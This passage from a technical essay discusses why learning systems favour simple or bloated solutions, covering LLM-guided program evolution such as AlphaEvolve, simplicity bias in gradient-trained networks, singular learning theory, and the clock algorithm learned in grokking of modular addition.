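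A penalty on connections is similar to parsimony pressure, so this result is closer to Ruffini's point about scarce resources than to his point about growth. In these experiments, evolving for performance produced a hierarchy only after the researchers added the penalty. But the problems were hierarchical, so the experiments don't show that the same penalty would produce a hierarchy for a task that doesn't contain smaller problems.

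Ravasz and Barabási found that the power grid of the western United States and the network of internet routers did not show the 1/k pattern, which seems to conflict with the finding above. They suggest that the pattern is missing because long links are expensive in both networks. The two findings may be compatible, because a penalty on distance forces nodes to link to nearby nodes, while a penalty on all connections removes the ones that contribute little. The studies also measured hierarchy differently, and a network can be a hierarchy by one measure and not by another.

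## Program search in which a language model writes the changes

Most of the searches so far made random changes to a program, such as crossovers or flipped bits, without regard to what the code does. In a newer kind of search, a language model, which is a neural network trained to continue text, writes each change. Its training text includes a lot of human-written code, and it can propose a whole working program in one step, so arguments about length that assume random changes apply only partly.

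### One round of the search

The best-known systems are FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind. Liang, He and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMaestro*, describe the loop that such systems share. Take the task of placing 26 circles in a unit square, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible:

1. The search stores a collection of programs with their scores. It often divides them into "islands" that evolve separately.
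2. It picks one or more of these programs as parents, usually favoring high scores.
3. It gives the language model a prompt with the parents' code and asks for an improvement. The model returns an edit or a complete new program.
4. It runs the new program. A checker confirms that the circles fit, adds up the radii and records the sum as the score. The program then joins the collection.

According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), an AlphaEvolve user supplies a goal description, a starting program and a scoring function that AlphaEvolve can't modify. *RadonBench* (2026) describes OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve that stores programs by both score and behavior, so it can keep a lower-scoring program that works in an unusual way.

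Selection works much as it does in genetic programming, and it ignores length unless the score includes it.

### What length means when a model writes the code

A language model writes code in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and gives each possible next token a probability. The chance that it writes a particular program is the product of the probabilities of that program's tokens. Suppose a 200-line program has 2,000 tokens, and the model gives each one a probability of 99% because the code is so conventional. The model then writes exactly this program about twice in a billion attempts. A program of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 20%, comes up about once in 100 trillion attempts, so the long program is about 180,000 times as likely.

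Written length therefore no longer measures how hard a program is to find. A better measure is −log2 of the program's probability under the model, which is 29 bits for the long program and 46 bits for the short one. Levin search guided by a policy makes the same substitution. In practice the long program is even easier to find, because the model can write it in many slightly different ways that all work.

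The model can also make several changes at once that would be useless separately. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) shows an edit that replaced a 14-sided polygon with two seven-sided ones, one inside the other. Such a change has a large coupling width, but the model can draw on geometry it has already seen.

But a language model also tends to return to the same program structures, which limits the search. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models modify programs that steered an agent through a grid. Each chain ran for 300 changes, and every valid change was accepted without being scored. Two programs counted as having the same structure if their IFs, WHILEs and sequences were arranged the same way, even if details such as directions differed. In 87% of the chains, over 93% of the changes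 led back to a structure that the chain had already visited. Chains that replaced subtrees at random didn't converge in a comparable way.

The researchers limited the random trees to a depth of four to keep them about as large as the model's programs. This suggests that repeated rewriting by a model doesn't always make code grow, at least when the language is very small and there is no score to improve.

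### How much the search adds to the model's proposals

If a model can write a good long program in one step, the evolutionary part of the search may not contribute much. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested two methods that omit most of it. The first asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second generates programs in batches and shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores.

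They compared independent sampling and the batch method with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine math problems. Each method had $20 per problem and used Gemini 2.5 models. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the batch method matched or beat it on six. On ten programming contest problems, where each method could generate 50 programs, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

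The math comparison includes only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so some of the differences may be luck. The simple methods also fell far short of AlphaEvolve on one problem, which asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve fit 593, while both simple methods found only 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, so this doesn't show that its search procedure caused the gap.

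Changing the space of possible solutions helped more than changing the search. In one problem about an uncertainty inequality, all the methods lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem to make it easier to optimize and to cover a larger class of functions. All three methods they ran reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large as the first.

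Part of what looks like the result of search comes from human knowledge about where to search. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for the circle problem contains expert advice, such as placing circles strategically at corners and edges. With this prompt, it reached the best previously reported result in all three runs, compared with one of three runs with a minimal prompt. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent months reformulating problems before AlphaEvolve could solve them.

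In other experiments, the evolutionary parts did matter. Vlaskin and Altmann (2026), in *Code evolution for link prediction in complex networks*, evolved programs that guess which connections are missing from a network. The score dropped when they generated every program from the original starting program (which is close to independent sampling), chose parents at random, or removed the islands, although they ran each variant only once. *CodeEvolve* (2025) credits its search components with making its best results possible. In *SimpleEvol* (2026), performance fell most when the search did not keep the best program found so far.

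The kind of task may explain some of the disagreement. A link prediction program can improve one useful feature at a time, which favors building on earlier programs. A program for a math problem can run its own numerical search for a good arrangement, so a single good proposal from the model may be enough. If so, the length of the final program depends mostly on how much code the model usually writes for such a task.

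### Whether the programs grow

Code tends to become more complex when a search keeps prompting a model to improve it, as van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Code Evolution Graphs*. They counted the names, numbers and symbols in each program. They also measured its cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through the code, and features of its syntax tree such as the depth of nesting. The programs were for three tasks:

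- finding the minimum of 24 mathematical test functions, with code by GPT-3.5, GPT-4-Turbo or GPT-4o
- packing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible as they arrive
- guiding a search for the shortest route through a set of cities.

Code size rose consistently in a system called LLaMEA, which by default keeps one program and asks the model for a new version. The trend was especially clear with GPT-4o. More complex programs tended to score better on the first two tasks and worse on the third.

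Van Stein and colleagues conclude that additional complexity can hurt performance, but their evidence is only correlational. On the route task, one version of LLaMEA found a nearly optimal program within its first 20 attempts and didn't improve on it afterwards. If later programs kept getting longer without beating an early short one, complexity and score would be negatively correlated even if the extra code did no harm. The correlations also depend on the model. On the test functions, deeper nesting was correlated with better scores for GPT-4-Turbo but worse scores for GPT-4o.

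Two other studies report program lengths. Pelleriti and colleagues compared the best program from each of 121 runs with that run's starting program. The runs used four systems and lasted 100 rounds each. *InferenceEvolve* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026) evolved programs that estimate the effect of a treatment, such as job training, on an outcome, such as earnings. Some of its searches scored programs against the true effects, which are known because the outcomes in the datasets are partly simulated. Others used a substitute score calculated only from data that would be available in practice.

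| Evolved programs | Compared with | Lines of code, relative to the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Math problems, 59 runs | Starting program | 1.33 times |
| Programming contests, 62 runs | Starting program, already long | About the same |
| Treatment effects, true score | Baseline programs (median 54 lines) | 1.9 times (104 lines) |
| Treatment effects, substitute score | Baseline programs (median 54 lines) | 2.2 times (119.5 lines) |

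The baseline programs for treatment effects were the shortest on all four datasets.

This is very little growth compared with genetic programming under random crossover, where trees can reach millions of nodes. The short runs may be one reason. In the math runs, the best program was typically only six steps from the starting program. Growth of a third in six steps is about 5% per step, and at that rate a program would be over 100 times its original length after 100 steps. The runs were too short to tell whether growth would continue at this rate.

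A large block of useless code should also protect the rest of a program much less than it does under random crossover, because the language model chooses where to edit.

The model also deletes a lot of code. Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30% of the lines added during a search were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier. Much of the editing therefore restores old code and need not make the program longer.

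A limit on the model's output doesn't seem to explain why the programs grew only modestly. In the treatment effect searches, the model had to write out the whole program each time, in at most 8,192 tokens. At three or four characters per token, that is about 25,000 to 33,000 characters, while the median length of the evolved programs was under 5,000.

### Which of the added code is useful

Some of the added code is probably useful. On data that the search had not used, the best treatment effect programs scored against the true effects had an error of 1.22 on one dataset, compared with 2.41 for the strongest baseline. On two other datasets, the errors were 0.86 compared with 1.28, and 0.60 compared with 0.77. Many of the additions are established statistical techniques, which take extra lines but have a known purpose. For example, 41 of the 96 programs had gained some form of cross-fitting,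 which makes predictions for one part of the data with a model fitted to another part.

But longer programs weren't always more accurate. The programs evolved with the substitute score were the longest overall, and they had a higher average error than the other evolved programs on three of the four datasets. The higher error probably has more to do with the score than with the length. Still, a program can grow because the search is optimizing for the wrong goal, and its line count doesn't show whether the growth was useful.

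Vlaskin and Altmann analyzed their best program, which uses 24 features of a network to predict missing links, and found that all 24 matter. The strongest human-designed method in their comparison uses 42 features and scored lower. During the search, the model proposed some nonsensical features, such as linking nodes to signs of the zodiac or to digits of π, but none remained in the top programs. The search had no length penalty, so evolution can discard at least some useless additions without one. The best program may still contain unnecessary lines, even though all 24 features matter.

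Another of their evolved programs, written mainly by the Qwen model, had 40 features, one of which was the difference between the ID numbers of two nodes. These numbers should be arbitrary labels, but in many of the networks they carried information about the links. When the researchers shuffled the numbers, the program's performance dropped significantly. The code for this feature counts towards effective length. It raised the score, so removing useless code would not remove it, even though the feature is worthless on a network with arbitrary labels.

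A more direct way to find unnecessary complexity is to look for simpler programs that do almost as well. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write programs that predict the next move of people and several language models in repeated rock-paper-scissors. The search rewarded accurate predictions, and it applied a form of parsimony pressure by also rewarding low Halstead effort, a measure of how hard code is to understand, based on its operators and the values they act on.

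For each group of players, many programs predicted about equally well but differed in complexity. The researchers chose the simplest one whose score was within 0.005 of the best, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.333. Some of the extra complexity in the other programs may be bloat, and some may make small but real corrections, like the code that Banzhaf and Bakurov removed from their evolved formulas.

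The chosen programs still differ. The one for human players tracks how often the opponent has played each of the three moves. The programs for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro use a 3 × 3 table, which also takes the opponent's previous move into account, and the one for GPT-5.1 uses a 3 × 3 × 3 table. Because the researchers chose the simplest programs that scored well, rather than the best-scoring ones, the larger tables are more likely to reflect how the players behave than to be unnecessary code.

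Line counts, symbol counts and Halstead effort describe the code as written, so they don't show how much of an evolved program is bloat. It isn't clear that anyone has measured effective length across many runs of such systems. That would require removing parts of an evolved program and running it again, which software built by Pelleriti and colleagues can do. Deleting each line of a 104-line program in turn would take 104 evaluations, about as many as the search that produced it. The result would still overstate how much code is necessary, because deleting the line that defines a useless variable can crash the program if another useless line refers to it.

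## Why gradient training favours simple functions

Ruffini asks how training could ever find a wasteful network, but his argument is about evolutionary search, in which programs start small and grow. Neural networks are usually produced by gradient training, which works differently.

A network is a program made of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. Common choices are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, and tanh, which maps every number to one between −1 and 1. The designer chooses the number of units and how they connect. Training changes only the weights and constants, which are the network's parameters.

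The program therefore has the same written length throughout training, and each pass from input to output takes the same number of steps. This prevents bloat, but it also means that training doesn't try small programs before large ones. Most networks are large enough from the start to hold a very wasteful program. For example, one network described below has more than 13,000 parameters for a task whose complete lookup table has 128 entries.

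Each training step measures the loss, or how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones, and calculates its gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. Stochastic gradient descent, the most common version, uses a small random batch of examples at each step. The gradient contains far more information than a single score, but it doesn't penalize complexity unless the designer adds a penalty for it to the loss.

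Researchers have two main explanations for why trained networks tend to compute simple functions. One is that most random parameter settings already give simple functions. The other is that networks learn the simple parts of a task first during training.

### What random parameters compute

A single unit is enough to show the effect. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if w1x1 + w2x2 + b is above zero. If we draw w1, w2 and b at random from the same bell curve centered on zero, the unit computes the 16 possible functions with these probabilities:

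| Function | Number of such functions | Share together |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 or always 1 | 2 | 55% |
| One input or its negation | 4 | 19% |
| AND or OR of two literals | 8 | 25% |
| XOR or its negation | 2 | 0% |

The output is constant whenever b outweighs the two weights, which happens for more than half of all settings. Functions that depend on both inputs require a more precise balance between b and the weights. This is the same redundancy as in programs, but parameters vary continuously, so we measure the volume of settings that compute a function instead of counting programs. Ranking functions by this volume gives the same order as for large random and/or trees.

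For larger networks, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* reported that a function's probability falls exponentially as its complexity rises, in line with the general limit on complex outputs. The measures of complexity again included compression, along with the number of operations in a short Boolean formula for the function.

To connect this with training, imagine drawing parameters at random until the network gets every training example right. By Bayes' rule, the probability of ending up with function f is

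P(f | data) = P(data | f) × P(f) / P(data).

P(f), the prior, is the share of random parameter settings that compute f. P(data | f) is 1 if f matches all the training examples and 0 if it doesn't. P(data) is the same for every function. If two functions fit the examples and one is a million times as common among random networks as the other, this procedure is a million times as likely to return it.

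### Weakening the bias

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this account by changing the prior. Their network had ten layers of 40 units and learned functions from seven bits to one bit, of which there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38. They trained it on 64 of the 128 inputs until it got all of them right, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any 64 examples, and picking one at random does no better than chance on the rest. They estimated a function's complexity by writing its outputs as a 128-bit string and applying a Lempel-Ziv measure, which counts the different "words" a compression algorithm needs to build the string.

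A preference for simple functions has to be very strong to matter, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each function has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any complexity. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), functions of complexity K + 100 bits are together about a million times as likely as those of complexity K, even though each one is far less likely individually.

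In a tanh network with small random weights, similar inputs tend to give similar outputs. If the weights are large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the function becomes irregular. Mingard and colleagues tested networks with weight standard deviations of 1 and 8. With a standard deviation of 1, the probability was spread almost evenly over levels of complexity. With 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but random networks nearly always computed complex ones.

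After training, the network with small weights typically found functions simpler than the target, while the one with large weights found more complex ones. The large-weight network made many more errors on unseen inputs when the target was simple, but both did badly when the target was very complex. In one comparison with 100 training examples and 10,000 samples, the small-weight network found no solutions with a complexity above about 70, and the large-weight network found none below that.

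Larger initial weights also change how gradient training proceeds, so the prior might not be the cause of these differences. Mingard and colleagues addressed this with a calculation that uses no gradients. They multiplied the share of random networks at each level of complexity by the chance that an accurate function at that level fits the training examples. If a function is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, its chance of fitting m examples is roughly (1 − ε)^m. The calculation predicted the main differences between the two versions across 1,000 training runs.

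The match concerns how complex the learned functions are, and two procedures could agree on that while choosing different functions. Earlier work compared the functions themselves. According to *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), the 2018 work on random parameters found that its estimates of a function's probability under random drawing correlated well with how often gradient training found that function. *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (2021), by Mingard, Valle-Pérez and two co-authors, made a more careful comparison and found approximate agreement for many datasets and network designs. Random drawing is far too slow to train a network of useful size, so tests on larger networks have to use approximations.

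The evidence from image recognition is weaker. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), larger initial weights and more layers again led to more errors on new images. In the digit networks that Mingard and colleagues checked, larger initial weights also made complex functions more common. But they could not repeat the prediction, because the networks were too large to calculate how likely each function was to fit. They also say that gradient descent may add other useful biases, especially by learning new features from the data, and that these probably matter for large language models.

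### Learning the strongest patterns first

The account based on random parameters leaves out the path training takes. This path matters because training time is limited, so the final network lacks anything it hasn't learned by the time training stops.

A two-layer network without activation functions is simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose it has one weight a in the first layer and one weight b in the second, so it outputs abx, while the correct output is sx. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the loss is (s − ab)²/2. With very small training steps, the weights change at the rates

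da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab).

Each weight's rate of change is proportional to the other weight, so if both start near zero, almost nothing happens for a while. If they start out equal, their product u = ab follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

The product grows slowly at first, then rapidly, then slowly again as it approaches s. Starting from u0, it reaches s/2 at time ln(s/u0 − 1)/(2s), so a stronger pattern takes less time to learn.

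A larger linear network can learn several such patterns, called modes. Each mode connects one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs with strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the starting weights line up with the modes, each mode follows the equation above independently of the others. The table shows how much of each mode the network has learned if all the products start at one millionth.

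| Training time | Mode of strength 4 | Mode of strength 2 | Mode of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 0.003% | 0.0007% |
| 2.5 | 99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 100% | 99.6% | 2% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The loss starts at 10.5 and stays there for a while, then falls to about 2.5, then to 0.5, and finally to nearly 0. On each plateau, the network is near a saddle, a point where the slope is zero but some directions still lead down. Moving from one saddle to the next adds one mode. The rank of the function the network computes is its number of modes, so each move raises the rank by one.

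The stages come from multiplying two small weights. In a one-layer network trained on the same task, every mode would be 63% complete at time 1, regardless of its strength.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends this account to networks with activation functions. In the paper, a function is simple if a network with few hidden units can compute it. A unit may be a neuron, an image filter in a convolutional network, or an attention head in a transformer. A large network can behave like a smaller one, for example when two of its units have identical weights. Exact gradient training then changes both units in the same way, so they stay identical. Zhang and colleagues argue that training moves through a series of such states, each with more distinct units than the last.

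*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that, in deep ReLU networks with small initial weights, the best direction for leaving the first saddle is close to rank one in the deeper layers. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other. This guarantee is modest, since the factor reaches 2 only at layer 16.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculate how long the first plateau lasts in networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh. It depends on how many layers start with small weights, and the total number of layers affects only the constants. If r layers start at a small scale ε and the rest at ordinary size, the length of the plateau is proportional to

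- a constant if r = 1
- log(1/ε) if r = 2
- 1/ε^(r − 2) if r is 3 or more.

Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 thus doubles the plateau for two small layers, but makes it 100 times as long for four.

They also find that stages don't appear when the network has a single output and the target combines several nonlinear features. In that case, all the features start growing together during the first escape, in fixed proportions. The network is still simple at this point because its activations are in their nearly linear range and its output depends on one combination of inputs. This fits a finding by Kalimeris and colleagues (2019), summarized in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), that a linear classifier can explain most of what a network has learned early in training.

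The theory of Rawal and DeWeese requires the correct output to have some correlation with the inputs. Parity doesn't meet this condition, because no single bit is correlated with the answer. Training therefore starts with no linear signal to follow, even though a short program can compute parity.

Learning simple parts first resembles smallest-first search, with rank or the number of distinct units in place of program length. If training stops as soon as the network fits the examples, it tends to stop at a low-rank function. But the order depends on how much of the data each mode explains, and a mode that explains a lot need not have a short description. The two mechanisms can also overlap. In extremely wide networks, a fixed function called a kernel, which depends on the design and the initial weights, determines what the network learns easily. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing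 Complexity* notes that common designs have kernels with strong simplicity biases.

### When a complex feature is worth its cost

How complex a function training finds also depends on the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest two-part description of the training labels. One part describes the model, and the other gives whatever information about the labels the model can't predict. For N examples, the total length is

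length of the model + N × (average bits needed per label, given the model).

The Bayesian account gives the same kind of sum. If a function's prior probability is proportional to 2^(−K), the negative logarithm of prior times fit is K plus the number of bits needed to encode the labels.

Marty and colleagues use the example of classifying photographs of birds as water birds or land birds. Most water birds appear in front of water, so the background is a simple but unreliable clue. Suppose a model that uses only the background takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty per label. A model that recognizes the birds takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.1. A third model also works out where each photograph comes from and uses that as a clue, which takes 11,100 bits and leaves 0.05. With these invented numbers, the total lengths are:

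| Photographs | List of labels | Background | Bird | All clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 1,110 | 11,105 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,200 | 11,150 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,100 | 2,100 | 11,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,100 | 101,100 | 61,100 |

With 100 photographs, listing the labels gives the best trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, so this account predicts memorization when there is very little data. The background model does so with 1,000 photographs, and the bird model with 10,000. With a million, the extra clues improve accuracy enough to justify the added complexity, although they may be useless for photographs from a new place.

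To test the account, Marty and colleagues trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5. Each image also had a color correlated with the answer and a small watermark from a set of patterns the network would have to memorize. As the amount of data grew, networks switched from relying on color to relying on shape in one set of experiments, and from shape to watermarks in another. Making color less reliable moved the first switch to smaller datasets, and adding more watermark patterns moved the second to larger ones. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all configurations.

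The match is very close, but the test's measure of complexity depends on neural networks. Marty and colleagues estimated the length of each model by training networks on one feature at a time and adding up the excess errors they made before they had seen enough data. A feature counts as simple if networks learn it from few examples. The experiment therefore shows that the speed at which networks learn each feature alone predicts which one they use when several are available, but not that they prefer programs that are short in some other language. The real networks also switched gradually between features, whereas the theory assumes that each model uses only one.

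### The volume around a solution

The explanations so far concern the function a network computes, but many parameter settings can compute the same function in different ways. Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, also distinguishes between these settings.

One explanation is based on how much room there is around a good solution. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and the loss is (a − 1)² + (b − 1)². Only a = b = 1 gives zero loss, and the area where the loss is below some small ε is proportional to ε. If the loss is (ab − 1)² instead, a whole curve of settings gives zero loss, and the low-loss area around any stretch of it is proportional to √ε. Lowering ε by a factor of 100 shrinks the first area by a factor of 100 but the second by a factor of only 10.

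In general, the volume is proportional to ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor, where λ is the learning coefficient. This coefficient is d/2 for an ordinary model with d parameters, and can be much lower if some parameters have no effect or can compensate for one another. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) points out that most machine learning models have such degenerate settings, so the number of parameters is a poor measure of their complexity.

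With n training examples, Watanabe's formula gives each region of parameters a cost of approximately

n × (average loss) + λ × ln n,

and the probability of the region under Bayes' rule falls exponentially with this cost. If two solutions fit equally well but have λ = 10 and λ = 12, then after 1,000 examples the first region is about 1,000², or a million, times as probable. A solution that fits slightly worse can also come out ahead for a while. If its loss is 0.01 higher per example but its λ is lower by 5, it remains more probable until there are about 4,200 examples.

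Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, apply the theory to Turing machines, which are programs written as a table of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape. To get continuous parameters, they let each entry in the table have some probability of being misread. They show that two machines that compute the same function can have different geometry around them, so Bayes' rule can favor one over the other.

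Murfet and Troiani's main example is a machine that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. Its table has 30 possible single errors. They ran the machine for two steps on all strings of one or two letters and found that 24 of these errors had no effect on the outputs, within the accuracy of their calculation. Two combinations of the other errors canceled out, so only four of the 30 directions affected the outputs. More of the table might matter with longer strings and more steps.

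The volume account does not support Ruffini's expectation that training avoids nodes that contribute nothing, because a parameter with no effect on the output leaves λ unchanged. A network that uses only a few of its units can have a large volume around it for the same reason that NOT R1 is common among six-instruction programs.

Extra rules may even increase a program's volume if they correct errors. Murfet and Troiani prove that if errors can occur in only d chosen entries, and a machine still gives the right answer despite up to C errors, then λ is at most d/(2(C + 1)). For 30 entries, this limit is 15 without error correction and 7.5 if the machine can correct one error. Error correction usually takes additional rules, so the longer program may be the more probable one. But the proof assumes that no errors occur outside the chosen entries, and the correction mechanism itself may lie outside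 them. In genetic programming, bloated programs gain a similar advantage from code that shields them against harmful changes.

The theory describes Bayesian probability with a lot of data, but gradient descent only resembles Bayesian sampling. Murfet and Troiani also expect the terms the formula leaves out to matter for programs. The mathematics of the volume account is therefore better established than its explanation of what a particular network learns.

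### When the bias changes or misleads

The experiments partly support the objection that simplicity bias comes from the designer's choices and not from gradient training. Increasing the weight scale removed most of the benefit in tanh networks, but barely changed the bias in ReLU networks. The long plateaus also depend on small initial weights. "Simple" partly means easy for the chosen network to express or learn, just as it depends on the choice of language in Levin search. The bias still matters because people normally choose designs and initial weights that work well on real data.

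The accounts also define simplicity differently, so a function can be simple by one measure and not by another. They use compressed length, rank, the number of hidden units, learning speed or volume. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) adds frequency, since networks often learn slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones. It also argues that the random noise in ordinary training can erase some of the structure set by the initial weights, an effect that theories based on smooth, infinitely small steps leave out.

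The simple function may also be the wrong one, as in the bird example. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* summarizes work by Shah and colleagues (2020), who gave networks two features that could each separate the classes, one with a single cut and the other with several. The networks relied on the single-cut feature even when it left a smaller gap between the classes and was therefore less robust. More data helps only if it contains cases where the simple feature fails.

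*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* goes further and recommends distrusting simple solutions to hard problems. If a very small network does well on a task that engineers have struggled with for decades, it has probably found a shortcut, so training a small network first can reveal that the dataset contains one. This advice is sensible for recognizing objects in photographs but would be a mistake for adding two numbers, where the short rule is correct.

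## Compact algorithms and piecemeal rules inside trained networks

A network's outputs show which function it computes but not how. To find out how, researchers look at the weights and the activity of individual units, then change or remove parts and see what happens to the output. In small networks trained on a single task, they have found a compact rule that replaces a memorized table. They have also found that language models can memorize large amounts of data and rely on thousands of narrow rules to do arithmetic.

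### Addition on a clock

The best-understood case is addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on this task. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers (about 3,830) for training and the rest for testing.

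| Passes through the training data | What happened in the main network |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorized the training pairs |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | A general method grew alongside the memorized answers, but test results stayed poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorized answers faded and test accuracy rose to nearly 100% |

Researchers call this delayed jump in test accuracy grokking.

The general method works like a clock. With a modulus of 5, the clock has five positions, 72° apart. To add 3 and 4, the hand turns by 3 × 72° = 216° and then by 4 × 72° = 288°. The total of 504° is one full turn plus 144°, so the hand stops at position 2, which is the remainder when 3 + 4 = 7 is divided by 5.

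The network makes these turns with sines and cosines. If w is 72°, then

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

For a = 3 and b = 4, these give −0.81 and 0.59, the cosine and sine of 144°. The network then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is right:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
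| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

On a clock with 113 positions, the answers next to the correct one would score 0.998, too close to the correct answer's score of 1. The main network therefore used five clocks that turn at different speeds and added their scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbors score about −2.

Nanda and colleagues checked this by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five clocks raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except the five clocks lowered the loss by 70%, so the trained network still contained leftovers that made its answers slightly worse.

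The method is compact compared with a table of 12,769 answers, but the network isn't a short program. The whole task can be written in Python as `(a + b) % 113`, while the network's dimensions imply about 227,000 parameters. Of its 512 hidden neurons, 433 each worked mostly on one clock, an average of 87 neurons per clock. Training changed the method and reduced the overall magnitude of the weights, but it didn't reduce the network's written length.

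### Why the general method wins, and when it loses

The networks trained with weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights).

Weight decay penalizes large weights, and the constant α sets the strength of the penalty. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that weight decay favors the more efficient method, the one that produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. A memorized table needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, while a general method can handle new examples without changing.

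Suppose the general method needs a sum of squared weights of 600, however many examples there are, and a table needs 0.5 per example. With 1,000 examples, the table needs 500, which is less than the general method. With 4,000 it needs 2,000, so training can lower the total loss by shifting from the table to the general method. The delay occurs because the network learns the table faster.

These numbers are invented, but Varma and colleagues measured the same pattern. They trained some networks on random labels, which no rule can predict, so those networks could only memorize. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to give equally confident answers, while networks that used the clock method did not.

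They also predicted that a network could lose a general method it had already learned. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until the networks answered perfectly, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to almost zero, and the subset size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of weight decay. The networks switched to a lookup table because, for so few examples, a table needed smaller weights than the general method.

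Near the crossover, some networks ended up with a mixture. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended with middling test accuracy, including one at 83%.

These experiments support a preference for small weights, which is different from a preference for short programs. The networks of Nanda and colleagues never found the general method without weight decay or some other form of regularization, but other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, which these experiments don't explain. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has another effect that works in the same direction as weight decay.

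How compact the method is depends on the network's design. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies found that the number of frequencies used by simple one-layer networks was about half the modulus (56 for a modulus of 113), while transformers used far fewer. Changing the training settings could also produce a different method.

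Work from 2026 has extended the clock to other tasks and networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found both grokking and the trigonometric identities in an image-generating diffusion model when the numbers were pictures. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) aims to skip the memorizing phase by restricting the network's design so that it has less freedom to memorize.

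*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) explains a case that had looked much less compact. Networks that learn modular multiplication seemed to use all frequencies at once. But multiplication turns into addition if we replace each number with its logarithm, and a similar trick works with remainders. With a modulus of 7, the powers of 3 are:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
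| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Multiplication modulo 7 can be done by writing each number as a power of 3 and adding the exponents. For 2 times 6, the exponents are 2 and 3, which add to 5. The fifth power of 3 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7, as does 12. When the researchers reordered the numbers by exponent, they found that the network used only a few frequencies. A network can therefore look disorderly because researchers describe it in the wrong terms, just as parity looks complex in a language without XOR.

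### How much a network can memorize

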